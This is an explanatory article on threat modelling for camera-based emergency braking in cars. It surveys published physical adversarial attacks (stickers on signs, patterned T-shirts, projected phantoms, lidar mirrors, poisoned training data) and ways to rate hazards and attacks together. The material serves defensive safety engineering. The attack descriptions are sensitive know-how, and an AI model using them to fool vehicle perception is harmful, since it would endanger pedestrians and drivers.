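These collision rates probably overstate the danger for at least one type of design, a car that also has radar. The simulated system relied on its camera detector alone to detect the pedestrian. The comparison also gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of the collisions at 35 mph would have happened without an attack.

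### Attacks on cars that people can buy

By 2019, researchers had claimed successful attacks on commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported what its authors called the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In *MobilBye* (2019), a drone projected false traffic signs to fool a Mobileye driver-assistance unit in a moving car. Tests on a single product cannot show how widely such attacks work.

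Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They put printed stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide them from the cars. The researchers designed the stickers using publicly available models, so an attacker would need access to the sign but no knowledge of the car's software. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

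Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent. The original papers, which measured how well the attacks carried over to other research models, reported an average of 51.6 percent. An attack that works 60 percent of the time would still fail three times in a row in about one case in 16, so three failures are weak evidence about any one combination, but 28 such results out of 30 are much harder to attribute to luck.

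The researchers found that one likely reason is how the cars store signs. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory when they passed its location, although the researchers had shown it for one second and then hidden it for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to fool the detector during the whole approach, while an attacker who shows a false sign has to fool it only once.

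Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. The chances that the attack succeeds against the whole system are then:

hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a success rate of 50 percent in each, the attacker hides a real sign 3 percent of the time and creates a false one 97 percent of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to measured rates, a hiding attack's success rate dropped from 87.1 percent of images to 45.1 percent for the whole system. A false-sign attack from the same earlier paper reached 87.6 percent for the whole system, although it succeeded in fewer images than the hiding attack.

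Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. Differences between the public models and the manufacturers' own software probably matter too.

The low test speed may also have made the attack less likely to succeed. If a car takes one second to store a sign, a 30-metre approach contains about 13 one-second stretches at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that succeeds in 80 percent of stretches would hide the sign for the whole approach about 5 percent of the time at 5 mph and 61 percent at 30 mph. The researchers could not safely drive faster on the roof, so the 6.67 percent may be too low for a normal road.

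These tests recorded whether the car displayed the right sign. They did not measure braking, and a driver can still see a stop sign that the display omits. The finding about memory applies only partly to pedestrians because, unlike signs, they move. A car that stored a pedestrian's position for a minute would keep braking for people who had already crossed.

### Braking for something that isn't there

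A false object can cause H2, and the attacker often needs neither access to the car nor knowledge of its network. *bAdvertisement* (2022) uses the word "phantom" for a two-dimensional picture of an object that tricks a driver-assistance system into reacting in an unwanted way. In the best-known experiments, which *Ghost Attack* (2026) summarises, Nassi and colleagues projected pictures of pedestrians and road signs onto the surroundings, and driver-assistance systems treated them as real objects. Shen and colleagues list this work among the few studies that used a real vehicle with steering, throttle and brakes under automatic control.

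The attack exploits the model's intended behavior, as *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) points out about projected lane lines. It does not depend on the unusual weaknesses that make a network see a pedestrian in a meaningless pattern. A detector that reports a pedestrian when shown a realistic picture of one is working much as it was trained to. The failure is a functional insufficiency, since a single camera image contains little information about depth. Nassi and colleagues also built a check that compares a detected object with its surroundings, and found it hard to get existing adversarial attacks past it.

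Lidar measures depth, but an attacker can deceive it too. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to make a lidar report obstacles that did not exist. The researchers tested the attack on a vehicle driven by the open-source system Autoware, with a safety driver on board. Every successful attack made the vehicle stop, in some cases so abruptly that the researchers judged a following vehicle would probably have hit it from behind. The attack therefore produced H2 on a real vehicle. This result covers only successful attacks, so it does not show how often the mirrors deceive the lidar.

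In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car stopped only when an error persisted. Pedestrians wore T-shirts showing a red flower, altered so that a network would mistake it for a stop sign. A single pedestrian, standing or walking, never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of a larger picture also failed when they stood still. When they walked alongside the car and stayed in its view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

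As a control, the researchers repeated the walking test with an ordinary picture of the flower, and the car stopped in three of ten runs, compared with five for the altered flower. With plain T-shirts it stopped in one. The gap between five and three could easily arise by chance, so the experiment does not establish that the alteration affected the car. The difference was much larger on the detector for which the researchers had designed the altered flower, where it worked in 32.57 percent of images and the ordinary one in 0.66 percent.

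The three stops with an ordinary flower matter to both safety and security engineers, because someone wearing a red flower could cause a stop by accident and an attacker would need less skill to cause one deliberately. The stops were not necessarily cases of H2, since the car slowed down on its way to a junction and the experiment did not require hard braking. The result may also be specific to one driving program, because the researchers considered 27 and chose the only one that reacted to stop signs as they required.

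### What a second sensor changes

The car's radar check should prevent most phantoms from causing H2, because a projected pedestrian has no body to return an echo. It doesn't help against the printed T-shirt, because the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle. A manufacturer could let the radar trigger the brakes on its own, which would make H1 rarer, but every false echo could then cause H2.

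The second sensor helps only if the attack does not affect it. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on OpenPilot, a program that steers a car and controls its distance from the vehicle ahead. They compared three versions of the car: one without emergency braking, one whose emergency braking used the same corrupted data as OpenPilot, and one whose emergency braking had an independent sensor. They conclude that the independent sensor is critical. In the second version, a single false distance can defeat both OpenPilot and the emergency braking.

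Chen and colleagues changed the distance or road curvature that OpenPilot's network output, by amounts taken from earlier attacks, instead of showing it a printed pattern. They note that only some patterns cause such errors. Their experiments therefore test how a car responds once an attack has fooled the model. Calculating a rate of hazardous events would also require counting the attacks that fail to fool it.

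The human driver is another safeguard in OpenPilot, which requires constant supervision. The simulated driver reacted after 2.5 seconds, and Chen and colleagues found that very alert drivers were notably better at preventing accidents when an attack affected the steering. Supervision can't help much in the pedestrian example. At 50 km/h the car covers about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, so a driver who begins to react when the pedestrian is 40 metres away will start to brake with about 5 metres left.

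An attacker may also be able to fool two sensors at once. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that keeps false lidar readings consistent with what the camera sees, so comparing the two reveals no conflict. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on five models that combine camera and lidar data in three different ways. The survey also covers work by Cao and colleagues, who used 3D-printed objects to attack camera and lidar at the same time. These experiments all involve lidar, so they don't show how hard it would be to fool a camera and a radar together.

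### Driving systems that use one large model

Some newer systems replace the separate detector, tracker and planner with one model that turns camera images into a path. This leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to check, but an attack on the images still does not automatically cause collisions. In *Off the Rails* (2026), printed patterns lowered one such planner's performance by 10.2 percent and another's by at most 3.3 percent. The resulting collisions were mainly frontal, and no vehicle left the road or entered the wrong lane. Changing the digital images directly had a much larger effect, but requires access to the car's data. The test with printed patterns used a single recorded drive, too little to rank the planners.

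*ReasonBreak* (2026) tests models that produce written reasoning as well as a path. It corrupts the text these models receive and runs them in a simulation where the car's earlier actions affect its later ones, so a deviation can grow or fade. Successful attacks added only about three or four collisions, depending on which text was changed. In some runs, the attack masked a failure that the car would have had anyway, because it pushed an already unstable path in another direction. Engineers therefore need runs with the text intact to tell which collisions the attack caused.

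### Errors without an attacker

Emergency braking also makes mistakes in normal use, and its designers choose which kind of mistake they prefer. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports on an emergency-braking monitor in simulated encounters. When the vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. When something crossed the car's path, the monitor braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable cases and missed the other 24 percent. It braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless encounters, or 1.12 percent.

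Its designers accept the missed crossings because the monitor is a last resort behind another driving system and they want to avoid needless stops. Even at a rate of 1.12 percent, needless interventions would far outnumber justified ones if dangerous crossings were rare. If one crossing in 10,000 were dangerous, a million crossings would produce about 76 justified interventions and more than 11,000 needless ones at these rates. The harmless encounters in the simulation may be closer calls than ordinary crossings, in which case the real number of needless interventions would be lower. Still, a designer might require a second sensor or several images in a row before the car brakes, to reduce needless stops.

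The monitor's errors come from a simulation, and its decisions rest partly on geometric rules, so these errors don't show how often learned detectors fail on the road. Gupta and Passerone mention two real crashes, a fatal one in Florida that involved a Tesla on Autopilot and another in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car hit a pedestrian. They cite both when discussing how robust vision systems need to be, and attribute neither to an attack.

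Researchers carried out all the attacks described here in simulators, in a car park or on vehicles under test, and none injured a member of the public. To estimate how often attacks will cause H1, an engineer needs to know how often someone will try and how often an attempt will end with the brakes off. The experiments provide evidence only about the second, each for a particular car, speed and level of access.

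## How is one threat model written for faults and attacks?

Engineers can cover faults and attacks in one threat model by starting from each hazard and working back to its causes. For the car with automatic emergency braking, they ask which errors in the data around the network could stop the car from braking for a pedestrian (H1) or make it brake hard without cause (H2). They then look for accidental and deliberate causes of each error. The resulting shared threat model has one record for each hazard, with both kinds of cause and the engineers' assumptions about each.

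Most of this is ordinary safety analysis. The rest covers what an attacker would need to cause the error on purpose, and whether they could do it again after the manufacturer fixed the weakness.

### Setting the boundary and the operating conditions

The system boundary determines which causes the engineers look for. If the boundary includes only the finished car, they may find a loose camera cable but overlook a mistake in the training images. For a learned component, the boundary also has to include the training data, the people who label it and the process that delivers new weights to the car.

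*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed example of the safety half. SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator and uses a radar and a camera-based pedestrian detector. Its developers identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", which correspond to H1 and H2. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but would have no chance to counteract ghost braking.

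The developers chose a very narrow operational design domain: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. They also assumed the sensors were clean. They left out security because the safety standard they followed excludes deliberate attacks.

In a shared threat model, the engineers have to record what makes each limit of the design domain hold. They can reasonably assume a clean lens if the car checks the lens and switches the function off when it is dirty. Without that check, the car may drive with mud on the lens, or with grease that someone smeared on it while the car was parked. Dirt then stays on the list of causes, even if the design domain excludes it.

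### Following the data

Next, the engineers list the data flows around the learned component. They include the radar, because the control program compares its output with the network's. For the car, the list is:

- light from the street to the camera
- images from the camera to the network
- detections from the network to the control program
- distances and speeds from the radar to the control program
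- labelled images to the training program
- new weights from the manufacturer to the car

Tracing the flows in order can reveal easily missed dependences between components. In SMIRK, the radar first detects an object. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the program sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the same image goes to an anomaly detector, which checks whether it resembles the training data. A set of rules then rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the system's confidence is still high enough after these checks.

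Both detectors therefore depend on the same image, and a dirty lens could affect both. The checks also run after a detection, so they can prevent ghost braking but cannot help a pedestrian the detector has missed.

### Finding causes for each error

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a systematic method for finding such errors. A team applies guidewords to each data flow, which are short prompts about how the data could differ from what the designers intended. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* includes a set of guidewords for perception in automated driving: "no", "non-existent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small".

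For the network's detections, "no" means the network misses a pedestrian, which leads to H1. "Non-existent" means it reports a pedestrian who isn't there, which leads to H2 if the radar returns an echo from the same spot. "Erroneous" covers cases where the network places a pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road. If the box around a pedestrian is much too large or too small, the control program may fail to match it with the radar echo and so not brake.

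General guidewords may not prompt a team to think of glare or gaps in the training data. Molloy (2022) therefore adapts established safety methods to perception systems, with guidewords chosen to cover environmental effects and the ways machine learning can fail.

For each error, the team asks how it could happen by accident and how someone could cause it deliberately. This takes both safety and security specialists. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher explain in *1.4 Impact of security on safety* that a team needs both perspectives to judge how likely an attacker is to exploit a vulnerability and how well a countermeasure would work.

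### Recording what an attacker needs

When the cause is deliberate, the engineers record the attacker's access, knowledge and ability to adapt. Access ranges from standing at the roadside to altering the training data. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 deliberate failures, and in seven of them the attacker violates no technical restriction on access. Wearing a printed pattern in front of the car is one example.

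Siva Kumar and colleagues also distinguish two levels of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker can only give the model inputs and observe its responses, while a white-box attacker knows the algorithm or has the source code.

How well an attacker can adapt depends partly on feedback. Someone who holds up a picture beside a road can see whether cars brake and try a different picture the next day, but an attacker who tampers with training data may have to wait months for the next software version and may never learn whether the attack worked.

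For an accidental cause, the team records how often the condition occurs and how long it lasts. Converting these entries into severity or feasibility scores is a separate step.

### Checking which safeguards can fail together

The team then lists the safeguards against each hazard and checks whether a single cause could defeat several of them. Fog, for example, makes a pedestrian harder for both the camera and the driver to see. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. But if half of the camera's misses happen in fog so thick that the driver also sees nothing, both miss the pedestrian at least once in 200 encounters, or 50 times as often.

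The radar check can also fail together with the camera. A life-size painting of a pedestrian on a wall at a bend might pass the check, because the wall reflects the radar from the spot where the camera detects a pedestrian.

Tests can share a weakness with the system too. If annotators follow the same faulty instructions for the training and test images, they will leave the same kinds of pedestrians unlabelled in both, and the test will not count an error when the system misses them.

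Finally, each cause gets a test and an owner who keeps the entry up to date. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the analysis periodically while the vehicle is in use, and whenever a safety-related component changes or new threat information appears.

### A record for H1 and H2

The table shows eight causes for the car. A real record would contain many more, with the assumptions written out in full.

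| Cause | Hazard | Origin, access and knowledge | Repetition and adaptation | Safeguards it could defeat together | Owner and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual pose, such as crawling | H1 | Accident | Recurs at a natural rate | Detection in every image of the approach | Safety: images of people crawling, sitting and lying |
| Fog | H1 | Accident | Recurs with the weather | Camera and driver | Safety: drives and simulations in fog of several densities |
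| Dirty lens | H1 | Mud, or a person who can touch the car; no expertise | Mud is random; a person can choose the time | Network and any check that uses the same image | Safety and security: smears of different sizes |
| Harmless graffiti or printed clothing | H1 or H2 | Accident | Recurs wherever the design appears | Detection throughout the approach; also radar if a picture is on a wall | Safety: ordinary prints and murals |
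| Crafted object | H1 or H2 | Attacker at the roadside who can study the detector or a similar one | Repeats at will and adapts after a fix | Detection throughout the approach; also radar if the object is solid | Security: search for effective designs, then test the whole car |
| Altered camera data | H1 or H2 | Attacker with access to the car's wiring or software | Repeats and adapts while access lasts | Network and any check that uses the same image | Security: attempts to insert false images |
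| Mislabelled training data | H1 or H2 | Accident during annotation | Persists in every car until retraining | Network and tests with the same labelling errors | Safety: independent relabelling of a sample |
| Poisoned training data | H1 or H2 | Attacker who can add or relabel training images | Can exploit the weakness at will and try again at the next training | Network in every car and ordinary tests | Security: checks on where images came from, and a search for hidden weaknesses |

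### Accidents and attacks that look the same

Harmless clothing and a crafted object can produce the same pixels. If a shop sold the flower T-shirts from the experiment by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, some customers might stop cars without knowing why, and an attacker could buy the same shirt to stop them deliberately. A smear on the lens would also look the same whether a passing lorry or someone's hand left it there.

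Mislabelled and poisoned training data can also be identical. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 pedestrians in a training set use wheelchairs, and none of them has a label. An annotator may have misread an instruction to label "people on foot", or someone may have removed the labels so that cars would miss wheelchair users. The training program receives the same files in both cases. Because wheelchair users make up only 0.2 percent of pedestrians, the problem would barely change the average miss rate.

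A small share of poisoned data can have a large effect. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that calculates doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Adding malicious samples at a rate of 8 percent changed the dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients.

A fault and an attack that have the same effect differ in intent and in how often they can recur. The safety and security teams can therefore share a test of how the car responds, but they need separate estimates of how often each cause will occur and different criteria for accepting a fix. If retraining reduces missed detections caused by ordinary printed clothing to the target rate, the safety team can accept the result. The security team has to search again for designs that cause misses, because an attacker can choose one that was not in the new training data.

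### What existing catalogues contain

Published catalogues can supply many of the causes. In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed deliberate and unintended failures in one document. Their 11 deliberate failures include crafted physical objects, altered inputs and poisoned training data. Some of the others, such as copying a model by querying it, cannot cause H1 or H2 directly. They still belong in the record if they help with another attack. For example, an attacker could use the copied network to design a pattern offline.

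The six unintended failures include distributional shift, common corruptions such as noise, and natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. These entries cover fog, unusual poses and harmless clothing reasonably well. The list has no separate entry for mislabelled training data or a failed sensor, although it includes poisoning, the deliberate counterpart of mislabelling. It describes attacks in more detail than unintended failures, including what the attacker knows and which system property each attack compromises.

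Microsoft later organised a guide to rating AI vulnerabilities around this list, but the guide covers only malicious behaviour. A team that used only that guide would miss the accidental causes.

NIST AI 100-2 (2025), from the US standards institute, and MITRE ATLAS, from a non-profit research organisation, catalogue attacks on AI systems, such as crafted inputs and poisoned data. Engineers need another source for hazards such as fog or a dirty lens. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compared the two catalogues with Cisco's own framework. They rated NIST's coverage of a system's life cycle as full and ATLAS's as partial, and rated both as partial on the supply chain. They also note that NIST describes its terms and definitions as not exhaustive.

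This comparison comes from a vendor that gave its own framework full marks in every category. It also has limited relevance to the car, because the safety category that Chang and colleagues compared concerns harmful content. A framework could score well in that category without including any causes related to weather or sensor wear.

For accidental causes, engineers can use ISO 21448, the automotive standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses hazards from functional insufficiencies, including those of learned components, and the triggering conditions that expose them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives bad weather and poor-quality reflections as examples of triggering conditions. Neither causes an error unless the perception system has a matching weakness. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety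 of the Intended Functionality* (2025) cites work that calls for test scenarios covering different weather, seasons and times of day.

The standard's list is not complete either. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, note that the standard provides no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions. They propose one that combines statistical tests with a Bayesian network, which models how conditions affect the probability of an error. Experts examine the scenes the method picks out and suggest which conditions might be responsible. The researchers then add these conditions to the model and test it again.

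Mislabelled data does not fit this catalogue well, because it creates the weakness instead of exposing it on the road. Requirements for the training data can cover this case. For example, SMIRK's developers required every pedestrian to have a correct label and a bounding box no more than 10 percent larger than necessary in any dimension.

### Is a crafted object a triggering condition?

Yan and Yin argue that adversarial obstacles and malicious traffic signs are part of a self-driving car's operating environment, and that work on SOTIF should take them into account. The definition supports this, because a person wearing a printed pattern is a circumstance in the surroundings that turns a limit of the network into H1.

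Borg and colleagues, writing about a draft of the standard, explain that it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. A teenager who holds up a picture to see whether cars stop is close to the boundary between the two.

A crafted object fits some steps of the SOTIF process better than others. In the process that Borg and colleagues describe, engineers identify triggering conditions and test the system in known hazardous scenarios, and they can do both with a crafted object. If the object's pattern makes the car miss a pedestrian, they can change the detector and repeat the test.

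The next step is to look for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimate how likely the car is to meet one. Suppose a fleet records 300,000 encounters with pedestrians and no hazardous failure from an unknown cause. If the encounters are independent and representative of future traffic, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the rate of such failures is below about one in 100,000 encounters. This figure does not include the risk that an attacker will later print a pattern designed to cause a failure.

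Adee and colleagues' method would have a similar limitation if engineers applied it to recordings of ordinary traffic. The engineers might find that a popular coat causes misses, but not that an attacker could design a worse one.

Some attacks, such as altering camera data or poisoning training data, do not fit among the triggering conditions because they are not circumstances in the car's surroundings. Engineers would still need a security analysis to find them. Adding crafted objects to the triggering conditions helps the team decide what to test, as long as the team leaves those objects out of any estimate based on ordinary driving.

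As a direction for research, Yan and Yin also suggest using universal adversarial examples, patterns of small changes that fool a network on many images, to simulate bad weather and sensor failures. However, Ford and colleagues found that training a classifier against small changes made it worse in fog, so such patterns could add to tests in real fog but should not replace them.

### The analysis of the TIGARS golf cart

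*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) applies a HAZOP to a research vehicle, considering both accidents and attacks. The TIGARS project's vehicle was a modified Yamaha golf cart intended as a taxi on private land. It used a camera-based object detector, a stereo camera for distance and a lidar to adjust its speed and avoid obstacles.

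The team focused on the data flows around object detection and fusion, the step that combines information from different sensors. They used standard guidewords and added malicious acts to the possible causes. Their general method includes extra guidewords for security.

One analysis assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the system, reasoning that once a vehicle is on sale, an attacker can buy one to study and practise on. This assumption avoids relying on secrecy. But if a team applies it to every attack, the record no longer shows which attacks take months of research and which need only a can of paint.

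The published example starts with the camera's data flow and the guideword "no action", which the team interpreted as no image from the camera. They listed two possible causes, a hardware failure and tampering with the lens. Either could stop the cart unnecessarily, because it makes an emergency stop when its adaptive cruise control fails. The mitigations were a cross-check with the lidar and checks before each test. The team also recommended checking that the camera feed was working and checking the image quality.

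The same checks can therefore help against both faults and attacks, even if they cannot identify which has occurred. But neither recommended check would necessarily detect a crafted object, because it can appear in a sharp image from a working camera. The team would have to consider such an object under another guideword, such as an incorrect value in the detector's output. A check that stops the cart whenever the image is poor would also let someone stop it easily with a can of paint. This conflict between safety and security needs its own analysis.

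Tests of the cart also produced accidental errors that resembled attacks. When researchers placed a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart, the detector often classified the whole panel as a "bed". They suspected that the white space around the picture was responsible. An attacker could have used the same panel to fool the network deliberately.

In another test, the cart sometimes classified a stationary object at a safe distance as too close. A single brake signal then forced the cart to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The researchers proposed requiring several consecutive brake signals. This would help with an occasional sensor error, but an attacker who could send false signals could send several in a row.

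The misclassified panel and the forced stop appeared only when the researchers ran the real cart on rollers in a laboratory, not in the fully virtual simulation. Simulation alone would therefore be an inadequate test for some causes in a shared threat model.

The HAZOP is limited evidence for combining the two analyses. It was one step of a seven-step process linked to PAS 11281, a British specification on security and safety. Later steps identify specific attack scenarios and rank them by their consequences and the capability they require. The cart was a research vehicle not built to automotive standards. Bloomfield and colleagues did not compare their results with those of separate safety and security teams, so the study shows that one record can include both faults and attacks as causes, but not how many more problems the joint analysis found than separate analyses would have.

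## How are hazard ratings and attack ratings combined?

Engineers can feed attacks into the hazard rating, or they can rate hazards and attacks in parallel on the same system description. The first approach tends to lose information about how hard an attack is to carry out. The second produces two ratings with no common scale, because HARA, the automotive procedure for hazards, and TARA, the procedure for attacks, measure likelihood differently. For the car with automatic emergency braking, both procedures can rate a missed pedestrian as serious, but the ratings lead to different design requirements.

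### How HARA rates a hazard

In HARA, engineers rate a hazard in a particular driving situation. H1, the hazard that the car does not brake for a pedestrian, gets one rating for a town street at 50 km/h and another for a car park. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the three factors:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
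- **Exposure** is how often cars are in the situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- **Controllability** is how well an average driver in suitable condition could avoid the harm. The highest class, C3, is for events that drivers can hardly control.

Engineers add the three numbers to find the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict the safety requirements are. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. An event with a lower sum, or with a zero for any factor, gets no ASIL. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, only one gives D, and half give no ASIL.

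On the town street, a collision at 50 km/h can kill the pedestrian, so the severity of H1 is S3. If people step into the road fairly often there, exposure might be E3. Controllability is harder to judge, because an attentive driver may see the pedestrian early and brake, but a slower one may react too late. With C2, the sum is 8 and H1 gets ASIL B, while C3 raises it to ASIL C.

To rate exposure, the engineers assume that the network misses a pedestrian and ask how often the car would be in a situation where the miss matters. Exposure therefore does not include how often the network misses pedestrians. The ASIL then determines how much care the manufacturer has to take to make such failures rare.

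This reasoning works better for parts that break than for learned components. According to ISO's standard on the intended functionality (2022), functional safety under ISO 26262 concerns hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. A network that fails to detect a person in fog may not have malfunctioned. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment* for low-speed automated vehicles therefore has two hazard assessments, one for malfunctions and one for functional insufficiencies.

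A component can also be dangerous without having an ASIL. Engineers label such a component QM, meaning that they consider ordinary quality management enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues, using a driver-assistance perception system as its example, that QM components can still contribute to hazards through functional insufficiencies. A low ASIL for the car's camera network would therefore not show that its misses in fog are harmless.

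### How TARA rates an attack

TARA starts from assets, the things worth protecting, such as the camera images or the network's behaviour. Engineers write threat scenarios for each asset. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), a threat scenario consists of an attacker, a means of attack, the vulnerability the attacker uses and the expected outcome.

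The engineers then rate impact and attack feasibility. Impact is the physical, financial, operational or privacy harm the attack would do. Attack feasibility is how easily someone could carry out the attack, given the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access it needs. The two ratings together give a risk value. Pavlitska and colleagues rate all three as low, medium or high.

Suppose an attacker wants to cause H1 with a printed T-shirt. The impact is high because the pedestrian could die. The attacker needs no access to the car but has to design a pattern that works on its detector, so an engineer might rate feasibility as medium. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the combination of high impact and medium feasibility as high risk.

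The engineers rate other ways of causing H1 separately. An attacker could do the same harm by sending false images through the car's wiring, but would first have to get into the car and understand its electronics. That attack would probably have a lower risk value because its feasibility is low. The engineers then decide for each threat whether to reduce the risk or accept it.

### Why the two ratings of H1 are not comparable

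| | HARA | TARA |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineers rate | H1 on a town street | H1 caused by a printed T-shirt |
| Harm | S3: fatal injuries | High impact |
| Likelihood | E3: cars are often in this situation | Medium feasibility: the attack takes some skill |
| Driver's chance to avoid harm | C2 | No separate factor |
| Result | ASIL B | High risk |

The T-shirt attack does not necessarily deserve more attention than the accident, even though the attack's "high" rating is at the top of its scale and the accident's ASIL B is in the lower half of its scale. The likelihood rows measure different things, since exposure is how often the vehicle encounters the street conditions and feasibility is how easily an attacker could carry out the attack.

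A design change can lower the risk value without changing the ASIL. Suppose the manufacturer improves the network until an expert needs a year to design a working T-shirt. Attack feasibility falls to low, and the risk value may fall with it. H1 keeps its ASIL B, because the HARA rating doesn't depend on how likely the network is to fail. The ASIL is a target that the design has to meet, whereas the risk value describes how exposed the current design is to an attack. Limiting the car to 20 km/h could lower both ratings, since a collision would do less harm.

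A table for converting ASILs to risk values would not solve the problem, because H1 has one ASIL on the town street but a separate risk value for each attack, including the T-shirt and the false images. An engineer who converted ASIL B to "medium" would understate the risk of some attacks and overstate the risk of others. Some teams instead try to express everything as numerical probabilities, which has its own difficulties.

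### Feeding threats into the hazard rating

*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015), short for Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis, joins safety and security analysis while engineers are still listing and rating hazards. It combines HARA with STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

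The security team first analyses the system with STRIDE, independently of the hazard analysis. It scores each threat by the resources and know-how an attacker needs and by how serious the result would be. These scores determine a security level modelled on the ASIL. The team then passes threats that could endanger people to the safety team as possible causes of hazards.

For the car, this would bring the false camera images into the hazard analysis as a cause of H1. A printed T-shirt is harder to classify under the six headings, because its wearer tampers with nothing inside the car and may not be pretending to be anything. A team that follows the headings closely could therefore leave it out. Once a threat reaches the hazard analysis, its ASIL depends only on severity, exposure and controllability. The effort needed to carry out the attack is still rated in the separate security level.

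Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues, in *A Systematic Way to Incorporate Security in Safety Analysis*, go further and rate the same hazard again, taking a possible attacker into account. Their example hazard is a car that accelerates by itself on a motorway. The car has an electronic accelerator, which replaces the cable between the pedal and the throttle.

With accidental faults only, the rating is S3 because the injuries can be fatal, E4 because the situation is common, and C1 because the driver can easily regain control by braking, using the clutch or switching off the engine. The sum is 8, which gives ASIL B.

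Lisova and colleagues then assume that an attacker can load software onto the car, in a workshop or through an internet update. The attacker might disable the brakes before making the car accelerate, so controllability could range from C1 to C3. At C3 the sum is 10, which raises the hazard from ASIL B to ASIL D. They also write the severity as "S3+", because a remote attack could affect many cars at once. ISO 26262 has no S3+ class, so the plus sign does not change the sum.

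In Lisova and colleagues' example, the higher level lowers the target failure rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, a failure would occur about every 100 days instead of every ten. They acknowledge that this would do nothing to stop an attacker. They suggest letting the ordinary safety analysis set the target for hardware failures and using the higher level to require stricter development, including penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. They also recommend separating parts of the system so that an attacker who reaches the throttle is less likely to reach the brakes.

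The example shows that an attack can invalidate an assumption in a safety rating, here that the brakes still work. But the rise from B to D comes entirely from controllability, and the rating doesn't reflect how difficult the attack is. An attack that any mechanic could carry out would get the same ASIL D as one that needed a year of work by insiders.

The method might not change the rating for the printed T-shirt. The T-shirt does not affect the driver's brakes, so controllability stays at C2, and severity is already S3. An engineer could argue for raising exposure from E3 to E4, because the attacker can step into the road whenever she likes. The accelerator example does not help settle this, because its exposure was already at the maximum.

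Lisova and colleagues also sort a system's interfaces into seven types, from those that nobody can tamper with to wide-area wireless links. For interfaces that require the attacker to be present, they assume that one action affects one system. A camera does not fit this assumption well, because an attacker can paint a misleading picture on a wall once and the picture can affect every car that passes.

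### Adding vulnerabilities to failure modes

Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) combines safety and security analysis component by component. It extends failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part of a design can fail and trace how each failure affects the whole system. Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues added security to this chain of cause, failure mode and effect in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*.

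For the pedestrian detector, one row of an FMVEA table might record "no detection" as the failure mode, low sun as the cause and H1 as the effect. The next row would record a printed pattern as the means of attack, the network's sensitivity to it as the vulnerability and H1 again as the effect. According to Lisova and colleagues, engineers using the method also characterise the attacker, take threat types from STRIDE and estimate the probability of an attack.

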